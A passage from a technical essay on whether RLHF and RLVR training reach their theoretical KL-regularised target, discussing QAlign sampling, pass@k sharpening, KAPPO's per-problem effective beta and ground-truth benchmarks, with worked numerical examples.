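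QAlign's average is 1.5 points higher than the DPO model's, but the DPO model is slightly ahead on three of the five benchmarks. Most of QAlign's lead comes from TruthfulQA, and without that benchmark the lead is about 0.3 points. These results are weak evidence that training misses its target, because QAlign was compared with DPO rather than PPO, the reward was learned, and accuracy after a vote among 1,024 responses is very different from a win rate. Faria and Smith also chose β so that the chain accepted about half its proposals, so QAlign and the DPO model may have had different targets.

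The weighted vote estimates the target by reweighting responses from the starting model, as the formula for the expected win rate does. With unlimited samples and the same β, it would give the same answers as QAlign. With 1,024 samples per question, it scored 8 points lower than QAlign, mostly because of IFEval. QAlign may not have fully reached the target either, but two estimates of the same distribution shouldn't differ this much. The gap is another reason to doubt any expected win rate estimated from a few responses.

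In a separate test on GSM8K, Faria and Smith trained a reward model on pairs chosen by whether the answers were correct, and sampled up to 4,096 responses per problem. Best-of-n was ahead of QAlign for a while, but then its error rate rose while QAlign's kept falling. Best-of-n got worse because of the same over-optimisation that Gao and colleagues measured. Running QAlign's chain for longer doesn't add to over-optimisation, because the chain only gets closer to a target that β has already fixed.

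Even if sampling did much better than training, that wouldn't prove the training algorithm caused the gap. Faria and Smith point out that a sampler works on one prompt at a time, so it avoids the compromises involved in fitting one network to all prompts.

A sampler could still test the prediction in Zhang and Ranganath's experiment. It would use their oracle as the reward, compare each proposed response with a fixed set of opponents, and measure the win rate of the responses in the chain. If the sampler reached the predicted win rate and PPO didn't, the prediction would be right and the shortfall would come from training. If a long chain also fell short, the prediction would probably be too high.

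*Probabilistic Inference in Language Models via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo* (2024) describes another way to sample from the target. Sequential Monte Carlo extends many partial responses in parallel, repeatedly dropping the least promising and copying the best. It also produces lower and upper bounds on log Z, and the gap between them is an upper limit on how far the samples are from the target.

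These bounds would let researchers estimate a trained model's KL divergence from its target, which equals log Z − J/β. The toy model with probabilities 60%, 7% and 33% has J = 0.72 at β = 1. If a sampler bounded log Z between 0.88 and 0.95, the model's KL divergence would lie between 0.16 and 0.23, a range that contains the true value of 0.20.

Any such comparison also has to hold the sampling temperature fixed. The prediction assumes a temperature of 1, at which the model uses its probabilities unchanged. Lower temperatures make it favour its most likely tokens. In the summarisation experiments by Rafailov and colleagues, human judges preferred a PPO model's summaries at temperature 1 to the same model's summaries at temperature 0 only 17% of the time. Changing the temperature can therefore shift a win rate by more than the gap between the predicted and measured win rates.

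### Automatically checked answers

Since 2024, developers have increasingly used reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which trains models on problems whose answers a program can check. The reward is typically 1 if the final answer is right or the code passes its tests, and 0 otherwise. Lambert treats RLVR as a separate stage from preference tuning, which relies on proxy rewards and noisier data. Checkers make mistakes too, but their rewards are much closer to exact than those from a learned reward model.

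RLVR reliably raises the share of problems a model solves at the first attempt, which is the result that matters most to developers. So reinforcement learning on a nearly exact reward doesn't have to fail as the oracle runs did. But many researchers doubt that RLVR brings models close to the best performance they could achieve.

Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k responses is correct. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (Matrenok, Menet and colleagues, 2026) summarises 2025 studies by Yue and colleagues and by Song and colleagues. In these studies, the pass@k gains from reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) often shrank as k grew, and sometimes the trained model solved fewer problems than the original. This effect is usually called sharpening, meaning that training concentrates probability on solutions the model already finds easily.

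Suppose a model solves one problem 90% of the time and another 2% of the time, and training changes these rates to 99% and 0.5%. The average success rate on a single attempt rises from 46% to almost 50%. But with 64 attempts per problem, the average chance of at least one success falls from 86% to 64%, because the trained model now usually fails all 64 attempts at the second problem.

The target distribution can't explain such a fall in pass@k. With a reward of 0 or 1, the target's odds of a correct response are exp(1/β) times the original model's. The target is therefore more likely to succeed on every problem that the original model solves only some of the time, and its pass@k is higher for every k. If a trained model has a lower pass@k than the original on its training problems, it has fallen short of its target, just as an oracle run with a win rate below 50% has. On new problems, poor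 generalisation could also be the cause.

The shortfall on hard problems can be very large. At β = 0.1, exp(1/β) is about 22,000, so if the original model solves a problem once in 1,000 attempts, the target solves it 96% of the time. But if training draws eight responses per problem, all eight are wrong 99.2% of the time. They then get the same reward, and an algorithm that compares them learns nothing from them. This is an extreme case of the low reward variance that Razin and colleagues studied.

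Researchers disagree about what pass@k shows. A high value at large k may come from luck. A model that guesses at random among 100 possible answers has a 92% chance of being right at least once in 256 attempts, even though it can't usefully solve the problem. So a fall in pass@k could mean that the trained model guesses less. Matrenok and colleagues accept that the metric doesn't prove a model has found new ways of reasoning, but consider it the clearest measure available.

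Sharpening may also be avoidable. Matrenok and colleagues cite work by Walder and Karkhanis, who trained directly on pass@k. Training with larger k increased the number of problems the model solved at least once, and let it learn on hard problems where ordinary training had stalled. Changing the algorithm can therefore recover some of the shortfall without a more accurate reward.

The comparison with RLHF has limits, because correctness isn't a preference. Suppose a judge always prefers a correct response to an incorrect one and otherwise chooses at random. The trained model's win rate against the original model is 50% plus half its gain in accuracy, so a rise in accuracy from 40% to 60% gives a win rate of 60%. Because this win rate depends only on first-attempt accuracy, it can go up even when pass@64 falls a lot. So although sharpening is evidence that training misses its target, it doesn't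 imply a low win rate.

The causes may also differ. In RLVR, the sampled answers to a hard maths problem often all receive zero reward, which leaves no training signal. With preferences, one response is nearly always at least slightly better than another, so some signal remains. A complete lack of successful examples is therefore less likely to explain Zhang and Ranganath's results than RLVR's.

Many RLVR methods also drop the KL penalty. Without it, any model that always answers correctly maximizes the objective, so there is no single target distribution to compare the trained model with.

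### Training towards a known optimum

Matrenok and colleagues kept the KL penalty and worked out the exact target for pass@k. It has the same form as RLHF's target, but β varies from problem to problem:

effective β = β / ( k (1 − p*)^(k−1) )

Here p* is the target's success rate on the problem. It appears on both sides of the calculation, but solving one equation per problem gives its value. The only inputs are k, β and the original model's success rate. The table shows the results for β = 0.5.

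| Original success rate | Target for first-attempt success | Target for pass@4 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 6.9% | 24.4% |
| 10% | 45.1% | 39.5% |
| 80% | 96.7% | 80.9% |

The pass@4 objective gives the policy almost no incentive to change on the easy problem, which it initially solves 80% of the time, because the effective β there is about 18. The incentive is much stronger on the hardest problem, which it initially solves 1% of the time, because the effective β is about 0.29.

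Existing algorithms can train towards this target if they use the effective β for each problem or rescale the reward to match. Matrenok and colleagues call this approach KAPPO. In their maths and code experiments, it performed as well as a method that trains on groups of k responses, and it used far fewer samples. One can also use the formula to check training directly, by comparing a trained model's success rate on each problem with p*.

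The same paper derives the target for a win-rate reward, which bears more directly on RLHF. The reward for a response is the share of the reference model's responses that it beats, according to a judge who is decisive and consistent. With k = 1, this gives the target for Zhang and Ranganath's identity transform. If there are no ties, the expected win rate then depends only on β:

expected win rate = 1 / (1 − exp(−1/β)) − β

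This formula gives the win rates listed earlier for a correct reward, such as 90.0% at β = 0.1, and it holds for any prompt and any reference model. The prediction doesn't rely on samples, so sampling error is not a reason to distrust it.

The reward is also easier to learn from than the oracle's. The program compares each new response with a stored set of reference responses, so the choice of opponent adds little noise. With a decisive judge, using 50 opponents instead of one cuts the standard deviation of an average response's reward from 50 points to about 7. Rerunning the oracle test with this reward would avoid extreme values. The formula would also give a prediction in advance, as long as the oracle's preferences were close to a consistent ranking.

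Researchers in robotics and control have gone further and built tasks around a known solution. In *Ground-Truth-First Benchmarking of Reinforcement Learning via Converse Optimality*, Ouerdane, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) point out that benchmarks usually rank algorithms by score without giving the best possible score, so even the top-ranked algorithm could be far from optimal. They start with a policy and a value function, which gives the expected future cost from each state, and then construct a task for which both are optimal.

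To check that the solution is optimal, one adds the immediate cost to the discounted expected value of the next state and subtracts the value of the current state, for every state and action. If the result is zero for the chosen policy's action and never negative for any other, no policy can do better. The learning algorithm isn't given the solution, which evaluators use afterwards to measure how far the learned policy is from the optimum. The tasks include simulated robot arms, vehicles and quadrotors, so they provide no direct evidence about language models.

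The same reversal would work for RLHF. Take a second language model as the target, π_T, and define the reward as

r(x, y) = β log[ π_T(y | x) / π_ref(y | x) ]

Substituting this reward into the formula for the target distribution gives exactly π_T, with Z = 1. In the toy case at β = 1, choosing 54% A, 30% B and 16% C as the target gives rewards of 1.69, −0.51 and −0.92. These are the original Bradley-Terry scores minus 0.92, so the judge's preference probabilities are the same.

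If π_T has the same architecture as the model in training, the network can represent the target. Sampling from π_T measures the expected win rate without reweighting. The trained model's KL divergence from π_T is −J/β, which can be estimated from the model's own responses. If PPO still ended far from π_T on its training prompts, the cause could not be the reward, the network's capacity or the prediction.
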